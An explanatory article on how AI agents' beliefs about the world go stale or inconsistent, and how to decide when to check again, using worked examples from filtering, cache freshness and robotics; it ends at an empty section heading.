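# Checking an AI agent's world model against reality: stale beliefs and bounded inconsistency

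## What an agent believes about the world, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment to reach a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser or a stock database. An agent relies on information about its surroundings, and some of it is wrong. The agent may have misread something, or the world may have changed since it last checked. Logicians and roboticists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and much of what they found applies to agents that run on language models.

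### The loop and the world model

An agent repeatedly observes its environment, updates its beliefs, decides, and acts. The usual mathematical description of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses throughout. When the environment is in state s and the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation that may reveal only part of the new state, and it must infer the rest from its history of observations and actions.

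Probability theory supplies an ideal way to do the inferring, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts at the centre of the loop. The agent keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. It first carries the old distribution forward through the transition probabilities, which yields a prediction. Then it weights each possible state by how well that state would explain the new observation:

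new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

Language-model agents rarely compute anything like this. They mostly work with single statements, such as "the supplier delivers on Tuesdays". Here, a belief is one item that the agent treats as true of the world, with or without a probability. The word means only that the agent acts as if the item were true, and implies nothing about an inner life.

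The formula requires transition probabilities, and an agent that has them, or some substitute for them, has a world model. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In a 1943 passage quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, he suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on one. Researchers still disagree about the definition. The Shanghai team defines a world model narrowly as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to another, within the limits of finite computing resources. They allow the term outside physics only for systems that represent a state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. A looser sense is more useful for software agents, so here a world model is whatever an agent uses to represent the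 present state of its surroundings and to predict how they will change.

An agent's world model must be compressed to be small enough to run, so it leaves things out and always differs from reality in some way. In practice, designers aim for bounded inconsistency, which means they allow a mismatch but keep it under a stated limit.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

For example, an agent that runs a small shop might query the stock database about bottled water at 9:00 and read "40 units in stock". It might also expect to sell about ten bottles a day. These beliefs already count as a world model under the Shanghai team's test, since they include a state, a rule of change and a prediction (30 bottles tomorrow morning) that a count could refute.

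*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, distinguishes three places where a language model holds information: its weights, its context window and an explicit external memory. An agent with tools also relies on outside records that other people and programs write to.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that water sells faster in hot weather, and many specific facts from the training text. They are poorly suited to storing a stock count. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists time-critical knowledge among their weak points, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than an external store.

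The 9:00 reading enters the context window, the text that the model can read while producing its next output. It stays there word for word while later text accumulates after it. Models make poorer use of material in the middle of a very long window, and *Memory in Large Language Models* reports that this problem persists even as windows grow. The window also eventually fills up. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) found that, across three families of tasks, agents abruptly began to fail at exactly the point where the span of facts they needed exceeded the window.

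Agents therefore use external memory, a store outside the model that they write to and read from later. In Project Vend, an experiment in which a language model ran a real shop in Anthropic's office, Anthropic gave the model tools for keeping notes on items such as cash balances, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the context window. Larger windows do not remove the need for external memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a long context does not store information across sessions and provides no way to delete an item or control who reads it.

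A note does not affect the model until a program copies it back into the context window. The same reading can exist as a line of tool output, a note and a later summary of both, and correcting one of these does not correct the others. A developer guide by Anthropic describes clearing old tool results while keeping the record that the call took place. This saves space and may prompt the agent to check again, but the remaining record shows that the agent checked the stock without giving the number or any sign that it has changed.

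The outside record can also be wrong. If someone breaks two bottles and does not report it, the database still lists 40 bottles when the shelf holds 38. An agent that rereads the database checks its belief against the record, and against the world only as far as the record is accurate.

### Four ways to be wrong about forty bottles

Suppose that at noon the agent still acts on the belief that 40 units are in stock, and this is a mistake. The mistake could have arisen in several ways.

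| Fault | What happened in the shop | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | The database showed 14 at 9:00 and the agent took it for 40 | Reading the 9:00 output again |
| Stale | The database showed 40 at 9:00, and customers bought 35 by noon | Reading the database at noon |
| Incoherent | Another of the agent's notes reads "sold out" | Comparing the two notes |
| Unknown | The agent never looked, and produced a number anyway | Searching for the observation behind the number |

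A stale belief was correct when the agent formed it but became false when the world changed. Rereading the 9:00 output won't expose it, because the output does show 40. A misreading was false from the start, and the agent can catch it by rereading the same text. An agent that double-checks only by rereading its own context window is therefore protected against misreadings, the first fault in the table, but not against stale beliefs, the second.

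Beliefs are incoherent if they cannot all be true, or if their probabilities break the rules of probability, as with a 90% chance that more than 30 bottles remain and a 30% chance that none do. Comparing the beliefs shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. At noon, 35 of the shop's 40 bottles are gone and five remain, so "40 units" and "sold out" are both false, and an agent that resolves the conflict by picking one will be wrong either way.

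The weights can be incoherent too. Quanta Magazine describes language models as learning "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another. In its example, a model that Harvard and MIT researchers trained to give directions in Manhattan produced nearly perfect routes. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, as one would expect if it had no single consistent map to reroute on. This evidence comes from a model trained for one task. Zhu cites contrary evidence from a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to develop a representation of the board. He also warns, however, that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions.

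The unknown fault is the hardest for an agent to detect, because there is no bad observation to find. A language model can always produce a plausible stock figure, even if none was recorded. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested storing a user's facts in a model's weights instead of in text. It found that such memory works well for recent material but cannot detect when a fact was never recorded. The paper's remedy is to check the model's answer against a text store, where a missing entry can be noticed.

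When an agent's beliefs come from the same source, their consistency is not evidence that they are true. From the 9:00 reading, the agent may conclude that it has four days' supply, that it doesn't need to reorder before Thursday, and that it can accept a customer's order for 20 bottles. These beliefs are consistent, but at noon only five bottles are on the shelf and all three are false. The agent needs a new observation to discover this, because comparing the beliefs with each other would reveal no conflict.

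### The frame problem

An agent keeps a three-hour-old number mostly because the alternative is unworkable, as John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in 1969 when they tried to describe in formal logic what happens when an agent acts.

In one of their examples, a person looks up someone's telephone number and then dials it. They tried to prove that the two people would end up in conversation, but the proof failed because nothing in the premises established that, after the lookup, the other person was still at home or the caller still had a telephone. People assume such things without effort, but a logical system needs them stated. This leads to the frame problem: with n possible actions and m facts that can change, one might have to write m × n separate statements, each saying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. A shop agent with 30 actions and 500 facts would need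 up to 15,000 of them.

One repair McCarthy and Hayes proposed was to describe an action only by what it changes and presume that everything else stays the same. Another was to let the system draw conclusions that "normally" hold unless it contains a statement to the contrary, such as one that the telephone network is down. They called these ideas very tentative. They also expected that such a system would sometimes derive both a claim and its opposite as probable, and thought this should trigger a search for the contradiction.

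It is usually reasonable for an agent to assume that things stay as they were, because most facts about a shop do not change in any given hour, and an agent that doubted all of them would have no time to sell anything. But this assumption misses changes that the agent neither causes nor observes. When the agent sells a bottle, its description of that action lowers the count, but when a colleague at the till sells 35, no rule applies and the agent's count stays at 40. A robot has the same problem when it tracks its position only from its own commands, a method called dead reckoning. The textbook section *Agents Modeling the World* explains that wheels slip and small errors accumulate until the estimate is useless, so it is better to combine prediction with sensing.

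Language-model agents assume by default that what they read earlier is still true, even though no one writes this as a rule. Text in the context window doesn't change with time, so "40 units in stock" looks the same at noon as it did at 9:00, with no warning that it may be out of date.

### Whether an agent could do without a model

An agent can avoid stale beliefs by not storing any beliefs about the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this position in the late 1980s, arguing that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations get in the way. A shop agent built this way would store no stock figure and would look at the shelf each time. This works well for anything the agent can easily observe, but it doesn't help with next Friday's demand, which can't be observed yet.

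Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a broad class of agents the choice does not exist. Their agents pursue goals that consist of sub-goals in sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. An agent counts as competent up to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem is that the behaviour of any such agent, with n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

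√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an order to the supplier arrives on time with probability 0.7, and an examiner wants to recover that number without inspecting the agent's internals. The examiner offers a choice: start with action A and have at most k of the next 20 orders arrive on time, or start with action B and have more than k arrive on time. The agent's first action shows which outcome its policy, its rule for choosing actions, treats as more likely. A perfect agent starts with B for every k up to 13 and with A from 14 onwards, so the examiner recovers the probability as 14/20, or 0.7. The bound tightens with depth, from about 0.22 at depth 11 to about 0.07 at depth 101 when P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1.

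Richens and colleagues also ran the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's premise, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank with depth at the predicted rate.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment, which must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and a second theorem shows that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from their behaviour. Even a competent agent need not have learned about rare events. The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but it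 doesn't show that the agent plans with that model.

For stale beliefs, the theorem's most important assumption is full observation, which means that the agent always knows the current state of the world. The theorem is about how the world changes. A shop agent could have excellent estimates of demand and delivery times and still sell 20 bottles when it has only five, because its stock count is out of date.

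*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that randomise and to environments they only partly observe, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, an agent whose goal is for a dashboard to show stock above zero has reason to learn how the dashboard behaves, but perhaps no reason to learn what is on the shelf.

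Another objection is to the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone and without randomness will do worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The earlier theorem still holds because it fixes the depth in advance, but its premise now looks unrealistic for long tasks. Lu, Wu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. Where an agent passes, the guarantee is tighter than the earlier theorem's, at about 0.03 instead of 0.07 for the delivery example at depth 101.

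To decide whether a transition passes, the examiner needs its true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone cannot replace this outside reference. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who infers the agent's beliefs by making sense of its behaviour may therefore recover a consistent picture that does not match reality.

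They illustrated the difference in a maze of 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took near-optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. They make no claim about what the agent's model contains at those transitions, since poor planning and a false model can cause the same failure.

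## How a belief ages, and when to look again

At noon, the shop agent still has its 9:00 reading of 40 bottles. It could discard the reading, keep treating it as certain, or trust it somewhat less than before. Probability theory lets the agent calculate how much less to trust the reading and decide when checking again is worth the effort.

### Predicting and correcting

The standard method is the Bayes filter. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it for a robot unsure of its position. The filter splits the belief-state formula from the previous section into two steps. The prediction step carries the old probabilities forward, and the correction step weights them by the new observation and rescales them to total 1.

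Their example has four squares in a row, and the third is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other squares look identical. It starts with equal probabilities on squares 1, 2 and 4, and tries to move east. The move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that hits a wall stays put. The predict step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot then sees no goal, so the correct step removes the 0.33 on square 3 and rescales the others to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the robot moves east again and still sees no goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74, so the robot is fairly sure where it is after seeing only blank squares.

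An agent that stops observing has only the predict step, and its uncertainty usually grows. Suppose the shop sells zero, one or two bottles in any hour, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At 9:00 all the probability is on 40 bottles. At 10:00 the most likely count is 39, with probability 0.50. By noon it is 37, with probability 0.31, and anything from 34 to 40 is possible. The chance that exactly 40 bottles remain is 1 in 64. An agent that simply rereads "40 units in stock" in its context window has skipped even the predict step. (Prediction can also narrow the belief state: if staff refill the shelf to 40 every night, the agent can be surer of the count in the morning than it was the evening before.)

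Kaelbling and colleagues warn against keeping only the most probable state, because an agent also needs to know how uncertain it is. A lost robot, for example, should perhaps ask for directions before it goes anywhere. But maintaining a full belief state takes a lot of computation. Their method requires listing every possible state, and a shop with 20 products, each with 41 possible counts, has more than 10³² of them.

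### How long a belief survives

It is much cheaper to treat each fact separately and track only the chance that it has changed. Take a wholesale price on a supplier's website that changes at random moments, at an average rate r, and suppose that the time of the last change has no bearing on the time of the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Divide the time t since the last reading into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no change in all of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches

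P(no change after time t) = exp(−rt)

If the price changes once every ten hours on average, r is 0.1 per hour. After three hours, the chance that the price has not changed is exp(−0.3), or 0.74, so the belief has a 26% chance of being stale. Its half-life, the time at which that chance reaches 50%, is ln 2/r, or 6.9 hours.

The formula gives the chance that nothing has changed, which can be lower than the chance that the belief is true, since a fact can change and change back. If a door switches between open and closed at the same rate of 0.1 per hour in each direction, a three-hour-old belief about it is right with probability 0.77. As the belief ages, that probability falls toward one half, the level at which the old observation carries no information about the door.

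Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, applied this model to search engines, which keep copies of web pages that other people edit without notice. To test it, they visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential pattern the model predicts. The evidence is weaker for pages that change very often or very rarely, because daily visits cannot separate several changes within one day, and four months is too short to learn much about pages that change once a year.

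The model also shows how much regular rereading helps. Suppose the agent rereads the price every I hours. The chance that its copy is current starts at 1 after each reading and falls to exp(−rI) just before the next. Cho and Garcia-Molina define average freshness as the fraction of time for which the copy is current, which is the average of that curve:

average freshness = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ exp(−rt) dt = (1 − exp(−rI)) / (rI)

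With r = 0.1 and a reading every three hours, this is 0.86. The result depends only on the product rI. If an agent reads a fact as often as the fact changes on average, its copy is current 63% of the time. Reading twice as often raises this to 79%, and four times as often to 88%, so each doubling requires more additional readings for a smaller improvement. These figures assume evenly spaced readings. If the readings come at random moments, at the same average rate as the changes, the copy is current 50% of the time instead of 63%.

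Average freshness suits a search engine, because users may query it at any moment. An agent that orders from the supplier twice a day needs the right price only at those two moments. The agent does better by reading the price just before each order than by spreading the same number of readings evenly over the day.

### Sharing out a limited number of checks

An agent that can make only so many checks has to divide them among its beliefs. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that, when change rates differ, checking every item equally often gives higher average freshness than checking items in proportion to how often they change (nine times as many checks for a fact that changes nine times as often). They report a proof that this holds for any distribution of rates.

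Consider one item that changes nine times a day and another that changes once a day, with ten checks a day to divide between them. The freshness formula gives these results:

| Checks per day (fast item, slow item) | Freshness of fast item | Freshness of slow item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (proportional) | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 5 and 5 (equal) | 0.464 | 0.906 | 0.685 |
| 7 and 3 (near the best split) | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.707 |

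Checks do more for the slow item because their results last longer. After a check, the fast item stays correct for an average of 2 hours 40 minutes and the slow item for a day. Moving four checks from the fast item to the slow one lowers the fast item's freshness by 0.17 and raises the slow item's by 0.27. The gains shrink as the slow item gets more checks, so the best split still gives more of them to the fast item.

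When checks are scarce, the best schedule can leave an item unchecked. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five checks a day to divide among them. The best schedule checks each of the first four items between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never checks the fifth. Using change rates from their crawl, they also predicted the freshness of a search engine that refreshes 100 million pages once a month on average, which was 0.12 with the proportional schedule, 0.57 with the equal one and 0.62 with the best one.

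These schedules treat every item as equally important, which is rarely true for an agent. If the fast-changing item is the price of the shop's best-selling product, the agent should not stop checking it. Cho and Garcia-Molina had only a preliminary result for unequal importance, which was that an item that matters twice as much deserves more checks, but not necessarily twice as many.

### The age of information

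Freshness records only whether a copy is right or wrong. Engineers who design sensor networks often use a different measure, the age of information, which is the time since the newest available report was generated. At noon, the agent's stock reading is three hours old, whether or not anyone has bought a bottle since. *Age of Information*, by Yates, Sun and colleagues, surveys this work on systems whose sources send time-stamped updates over limited resources.

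Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed in 2012 that sending updates too often can make information older. Suppose a shelf camera sends reports to an agent that processes them in order of arrival and needs a minute for each on average. If the camera sends few reports, the agent's information is old because nothing newer exists. If it sends many, they form a queue, and each report ages while it waits behind earlier ones. When both the arrivals and the processing times are random, in the sense of the Poisson model above, the average age is

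(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of reports the agent can process per minute and ρ is the fraction of the time it is busy. With μ = 1, a report every ten minutes gives an average age of 11 minutes. A report about every 1.9 minutes, which keeps the agent busy 53% of the time, lowers the age to 3.5 minutes, close to the minimum. A report every 1.1 minutes raises it again to more than 10. The remedy is to process the newest report first and discard the ones it has overtaken, since an agent that wants the present stock count has no use for the count from ten minutes ago.

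The age of information keeps growing even while a reading is still correct. A variant, the age of incorrect information, counts only the time the agent has been wrong. Cho and Garcia-Molina had already used a similar measure for web pages, in which a copy's "age" stays at zero until the original changes, then grows. For the supplier's price, with r = 0.1 and a reading three hours old, the age of information is three hours, but the expected time spent out of date is about 25 minutes.

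The choice of measure affects which beliefs the agent should check. In the example with five items, under the schedule that minimises Cho and Garcia-Molina's age, the agent checks the slowest-changing item 0.84 times a day and the fastest-changing 1.09 times, so it no longer neglects the fastest. An item that the agent never checks can lower average freshness only so far, because at worst the belief is wrong all the time, but its age grows without limit. Freshness is therefore the better guide when a wrong belief does the same harm however long it has been wrong, and age is better when the harm builds up, as when a freezer stays too warm.

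### When another look is worth it

For a single decision, the agent can compare what a look costs with what it would save. It should look again when

P(stale) × loss from acting on the stale belief > cost of looking

Suppose the agent is about to quote a customer a price, and would lose $20 if the supplier's price had changed. Checking costs $1 in fees and delay. After three hours the expected loss is 0.26 × $20, or about $5, so the agent should check. Under the exponential model, a check becomes worthwhile once the age of the reading exceeds

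t = −ln(1 − cost/loss) / r

which is 31 minutes here. If a wrong price would cost only $2, the agent could wait 6.9 hours, and if it would cost less than $1, a check would never pay. The time t runs until the agent acts, so it includes any time the agent spends deliberating after the reading.

This rule is a shortcut. In the full calculation that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, no action is purely for gathering information or purely for changing the world. A robot that drives forward may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing, and one that stops to ask the way arrives later. The agent weighs each action by the information, the reward and the change of state it brings. Like the full calculation, the shortcut makes the need to check depend on the decision. A three-hour-old price may be good enough for a quote on two bottles but not on two thousand. The textbook section *Agents Modeling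 the World* notes that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes a system built on much the same principle. The system stores answers, lists of search results and page contents for reuse by language models that answer questions by searching the web. It reuses a stored answer only if the estimated chance that it is stale is at most 10%. The limit is 20% for a list of results and 35% for page contents. The look-again rule gives the same 10% limit when using a stale answer is ten times as bad as having to look again.

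They sorted questions into classes and fitted a half-life for each from repeated visits to real pages. The half-lives included 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial facts and news, and 16 days for company facts and policies. They assumed that answers go stale 1.5 times as fast as pages, so under the 10% limit the system can reuse an answer about the news for about an hour and a half. When they tested the system on pages 24 hours old, it avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the items it reused came from pages that had changed. That share was 23.1% for a version that used the same half-lives as fixed expiry times, because it kept reusing items until their chance of being stale reached 50%.

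Mansoor and colleagues' results also test the rule's assumptions, starting with the assumption that the change rate is known. The stale share was 1.4% when they fitted the half-lives and measured the errors on the same data, but 3.3% when they fitted on changes within one hour and tested at 24 hours. They attribute the gap to using a single exponential rate, which cannot describe both the rapid small changes and the slower drift. Some of the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, also blocked their crawler, which at first made fast-changing topics look more stable than they were.

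An agent can also underestimate how often a fact changes when it relies on its own checks. If it checks once a day and finds a change on six days out of ten, the rate seems to be 0.6 changes a day, but some of those days probably had several changes. Under the exponential model, the chance of at least one change in a day is 1 − exp(−r), where r is the average number of changes per day. Setting this chance to 0.6 gives a rate of 0.92. Other facts change on a schedule rather than at random. If the supplier posts new prices every Monday at 8:00, a price read on Monday at 7:55 is unreliable ten minutes later, while one read at 8:05 is reliable until the following Monday at 8:00.

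The rule also assumes that a check is reliable and that the resources it uses are known. Mansoor and colleagues planned to use a quick check in which the system asks a web server whether a page has changed and downloads it only if it has. In a live test, only 11.3% of servers gave the "not modified" reply that this method depends on, and the requests took 565 milliseconds on average instead of the 150 they had assumed. If a check catches a stale belief only with probability d, its expected benefit is multiplied by d, and the agent should look only when d × P(stale) × loss exceeds the value of the resources the check uses.

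A change may also make no difference to the decision. Mansoor and colleagues counted a page as changed if its main text differed in any way, and the fitted half-life was 22 days even for questions about history and definitions. Historical facts do not change every few weeks, so this half-life must mostly reflect edits to the pages. A language model judged 396 detected changes and found that only 34.3% would make the stored answer wrong. The judge was a small model, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rule should use the chance of a change that matters, which can be far lower than the chance of any change.

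Finally, the rule assumes that facts change independently. If a conclusion rests on five prices, each with a 0.74 chance of being unchanged, the chance that all five are unchanged is only 0.22 if they change independently. If one supplier always revises all five together, the chance is 0.74. Checking one price is then enough to confirm the rest, and if that price has changed, the agent has reason to distrust the other four. An agent that tracks the age of each belief separately will miss this connection.

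### Whether language models notice the time

An agent can apply the rule only if it accounts for how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which an agent had already looked something up with a tool and the user then asked a question that depended on the result. The 76 scenarios ranged from stock markets to archives. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident.

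They scored 18 models on the average of how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, since nothing in the text showed how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Timestamps led most models to call the tool more often, both when people wanted it and when they did not. Models also called it more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they were using the number of turns as a rough measure of elapsed time.

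A reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Worked examples of when to call the tool helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Fine-tuning worked much better, and several small open models improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen in training. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what newer ones can do. The study judged models against human preferences and did not measure the consequences of a stale answer or an extra call. *ChronoState* (2026) studies another approach, in which the surrounding system passes the elapsed time to the model as a separate number outside the prompt. The tests used a controlled setting without a full agent loop.

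### Expiry times for stored memories

If the model can't track time reliably, the memory system can do it instead. The simplest method is a fixed limit. *NeuSymMS* (2026) deactivates short-term facts that are more than 24 hours old and haven't been used, but stores personal facts and preferences as long-term from the start. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sorts facts into eleven categories by how they change, with half-lives such as four days for logistics and five for obligations. A constant rate handles scheduled changes badly, so it can also expire a fact at a known time. For example, a note about a 6 a.m. flight lapses once the flight has left.

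*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate decay rate for each memory, an idea taken from scrub jays, which remember what food they hid, where and when. On a test of questions about events, its system scored 2.66 points higher than Mem0, a widely used memory system. The advantage shrank with stronger language models, and the system did worse than the alternatives on tasks that require merging old and new facts. Decay rates therefore seem useful for facts that go out of date, but they do not replace updating a memory when new information arrives.

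Several of these designs measure the wrong interval for estimating staleness. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a memory's relevance decays with the time since the agent last retrieved it. *NeuSymMS* promotes a short-term fact to long-term storage after three uses, and in *Fortunate Recall* frequent access also helps a fact persist. Use is a sensible basis for deciding what to keep within easy reach, but retrieving a fact doesn't check whether it is still true. If the agent uses an outdated supplier price every day, the decay restarts every day and the price never expires. The system needs to record when someone last checked the fact against its source.

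Expiry can also delete a belief that is still useful. A price with a 26% chance of being stale is probably still right, and an agent that deletes it has no price to work with. Under the look-again rule, the memory system would keep the price, attach the date of the last check, and let the agent decide whether its next decision justifies checking again.

That decision depends on an estimate of how fast the fact changes, and agents often discard the evidence for it when they write the note. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements that differed only in tense, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first wording suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models' notes changed the first wording to the plain present and left the second as it was; the reverse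 never happened. This loss can affect what an agent does later. One model, GLM-5.2, acted without asking the user on 64% of notes that read "works" and 40% of those that read "is working". Other models showed a smaller difference, no difference or, in one case, the opposite, so the effect on behaviour is less certain than the loss of wording. Panthi and colleagues recommend that memory systems keep the user's own words.

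## Testing predictions against what is observed

When the agent looks again, it can compare the new value with the one it expected. The difference is the prediction error. Some error is normal because sensors are imprecise and the world is partly random, so the agent needs a rule for deciding when an error is too large.

### How large an error is normal

The standard rule comes from the Kalman filter, a version of the Bayes filter for quantities such as positions and temperatures. It reduces the belief state to a best estimate and a variance, which is the average squared error the filter expects in that estimate. When a reading differs from the estimate, the difference may come from error in the belief or error in the sensor, so the expected variance of the prediction error is the sum of the two variances. The test divides the squared error by that sum:

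test statistic = (reading − estimate)² / (belief variance + sensor variance)

If the filter's assumptions are right, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable) and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that the designer's chosen false alarm rate determines the threshold. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63.

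Suppose the shop agent monitors a freezer. After the last reading, its estimate is −18 °C with a variance of 1. The thermometer then sends nothing for four hours. Because the temperature may drift, the estimate's variance grows by 0.5 each hour, to 3. The thermometer's own variance is 1. When the next reading is −15 °C, the error is 3 degrees and the statistic is 9/(3 + 1) = 2.25, so the reading passes. A filter that ignored the gap would keep the estimate's variance at 1, get 9/(1 + 1) = 4.5, and reject a sound reading. After gaps of this length, it would reject about 17% of sound readings instead of 5%.

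Allowing for age also makes the test less sensitive. With an expected variance of 4, only errors above 3.9 degrees trigger it. If a fault added 3 degrees to the ordinary drift, the test would miss it about two times in three.

A designer can detect smaller problems by averaging the statistic over many readings. The average should be close to 1. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a higher average means the filter understates its uncertainty or its estimates are biased, and a lower one means it overstates its uncertainty. The freezer filter that ignores ageing would average 2 after four-hour gaps, so this test would detect its error.

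However, many filters discard readings that fail the test, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual interpretation does not hold for the readings that remain. In the freezer example, the overconfident filter's average over the readings it accepts is about 0.99, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. A correct filter's average over its accepted readings is 0.76, which looks too cautious. The designer should therefore compute the average before discarding any readings.

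### Whether the belief or the sensor is wrong

If the reading were −13 °C, the statistic would be 25/4 = 6.25 and the test would fail. The freezer may have broken down, or someone may have moved the thermometer next to the door. The statistic is the same in both cases, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the belief or the sensor is wrong. More readings from the same thermometer may not help, because a misplaced thermometer would keep reading high. A second thermometer would distinguish between the two explanations.

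Without a second source, designers have to decide in advance whether to distrust the prediction or the observation when the two disagree. *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005) describes a museum guide robot that located itself by measuring distances to the walls. Visitors often surrounded it. A row of people looks like a wall to a distance sensor, and the filter that estimated the robot's position treated each reading as independent evidence, so a crowd that stood still could make the robot confident in the wrong position. The book's remedy is to discard readings that an unexpected object probably caused. In one run through a crowd, the standard filter's final estimate was 19 cm off, while the version that discarded such readings was 1 cm off.

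An agent that discards every surprising reading can never find out that its belief is wrong. Thrun and colleagues avoided this by discarding a robot's distance readings only when they were surprisingly short. People standing in front of a wall make the measured distance shorter, never longer, so a surprisingly long reading still counts as evidence that the robot is wrong about where it is. Many sensors lack this asymmetry, and for those Thrun and colleagues suggest limiting the fraction of readings that the filter may reject.

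### Recovering from a confident mistake

Roboticists study the extreme case as the kidnapped-robot problem, in which someone picks up a robot that has correctly estimated its position and puts it down elsewhere, without any signal to the robot that it has been moved. *Particle Filters in Robotics* (2013) reports that judges at RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, did this at random moments.

Many robots track their position with a particle filter, which represents the belief state as a large set of guesses called particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle according to the robot's last command and weights it by how well that position would explain the new reading. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing heavier particles more often, so the particles gather around positions that fit the readings. If someone moves the robot after all the particles have gathered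 around one position, no particle is near the robot's true position, and further readings cannot help because the filter only copies particles it already has.

The remedy is to add some particles at random positions. To decide how many, Thrun and colleagues use the average weight of the particles, which estimates how probable the latest reading was under the current belief. Their algorithm keeps a short-run average of this quantity, w_fast, and a long-run average, w_slow. It replaces each particle with a random one with probability

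max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

Suppose the average weight has been steady at 0.8 and drops to 0.1 when someone moves the robot. If each new reading moves w_fast 20% of the way towards the latest value and w_slow 1% of the way, the filter replaces 17% of the particles after one reading and 57% after five. If the drop was only brief, w_fast recovers and the share of particles replaced falls again. Because the filter compares the two averages, the designer doesn't need to know in advance what weight is normal for a particular sensor.

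*Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested a trigger of this kind on a simulated drone in a two-room office. After a kidnapping, the drone recovered its position in 2.9 seconds, while a standard particle filter took 16.9 seconds. But the trigger responds to sudden drops. If dust builds up on a sensor over several weeks, both averages fall together, their ratio stays close to 1, and the filter adds almost no new particles.

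### When no hypothesis fits

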